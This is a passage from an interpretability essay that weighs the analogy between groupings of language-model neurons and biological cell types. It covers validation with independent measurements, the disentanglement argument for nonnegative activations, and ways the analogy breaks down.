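Researchers can also test a grouping with independent measurements, as long as they don't use those measurements to form the groups. ADAG groups neurons using both the causes and the effects of their activation, so neither can independently confirm the groups. A researcher could instead group neurons by the text that activates them, then check whether the members of each group have similar weights to later layers and similar effects when ablated. To look for a continuum, the researcher could check whether members near a group's boundary behave more like the neighbouring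 group, as in the motor cortex.

### Where the analogy fails

Cell types have causes that biologists can study separately from what the cells do. *Integration of Spatial and Temporal Patterning* describes research on how a cell's position and when it forms in the embryo help determine its type. According to *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations*, each mature type of nerve cell in the worm *C. elegans* has its own combination of homeodomain proteins, a family of transcription factors. Some biologists define types by similarity, and others by common evolutionary descent, which is one of the definitions that *Cell types as species* compares.

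Types of neurons in a network layer can be defined only by similarity. Before training, the neurons' weights usually come from the same random distribution, and swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, so any types must come from training. Networks also have no equivalent of gene expression to provide separate evidence of a neuron's type. Activations, output effects and ablation results all follow from the same weights, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

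Training can still create types from units that start out alike. *Disentanglement with biological constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in a simple linear setting, each neuron in the most economical representation responds to at most one independent factor if activations can't be negative. Suppose two factors vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1. If each of two neurons represents one factor, it needs a constant of 1 to keep its activation from going below zero, and the two squared activations add up to 2.67 on average. If each neuron instead mixes the factors with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 (one of which may be negative), it needs a constant of 1.4, because both contributions can be at their lowest together, and the average total rises to 4.59.

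Networks trained with these constraints developed separate groups of units for separate factors, even on problems more complex than those the proof covers. Whittington and colleagues use the same argument to explain why the brain has one kind of cell for an animal's location and another for its position relative to objects. But language models may not meet the proof's conditions. Neurons in models such as Llama 3 can have negative activations. The proof also assumes at least as many neurons as factors, whereas superposition arises when a model has fewer neurons than factors.

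A retinal cell type also contains many near-copies, because each cell covers a different part of the scene. A transformer applies the same neurons at every token, so it does not need a copy for each position. The members of a feature family, such as the seven weekday features, represent different things, so they are more like related types than cells of one type. The tiling test therefore has no direct counterpart in a language model.

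Dictionary features are even less like cells than network neurons are, because enlarging a dictionary changes the features to be grouped, while dividing a cluster in the mouse atlas leaves its cells unchanged. But a network researcher can record every neuron exactly, on any input, and repeat the experiment after removing a group. If no gaps appear between groups of neurons, missing cells or noisy recordings can't be the reason, although a poor choice of inputs still can.
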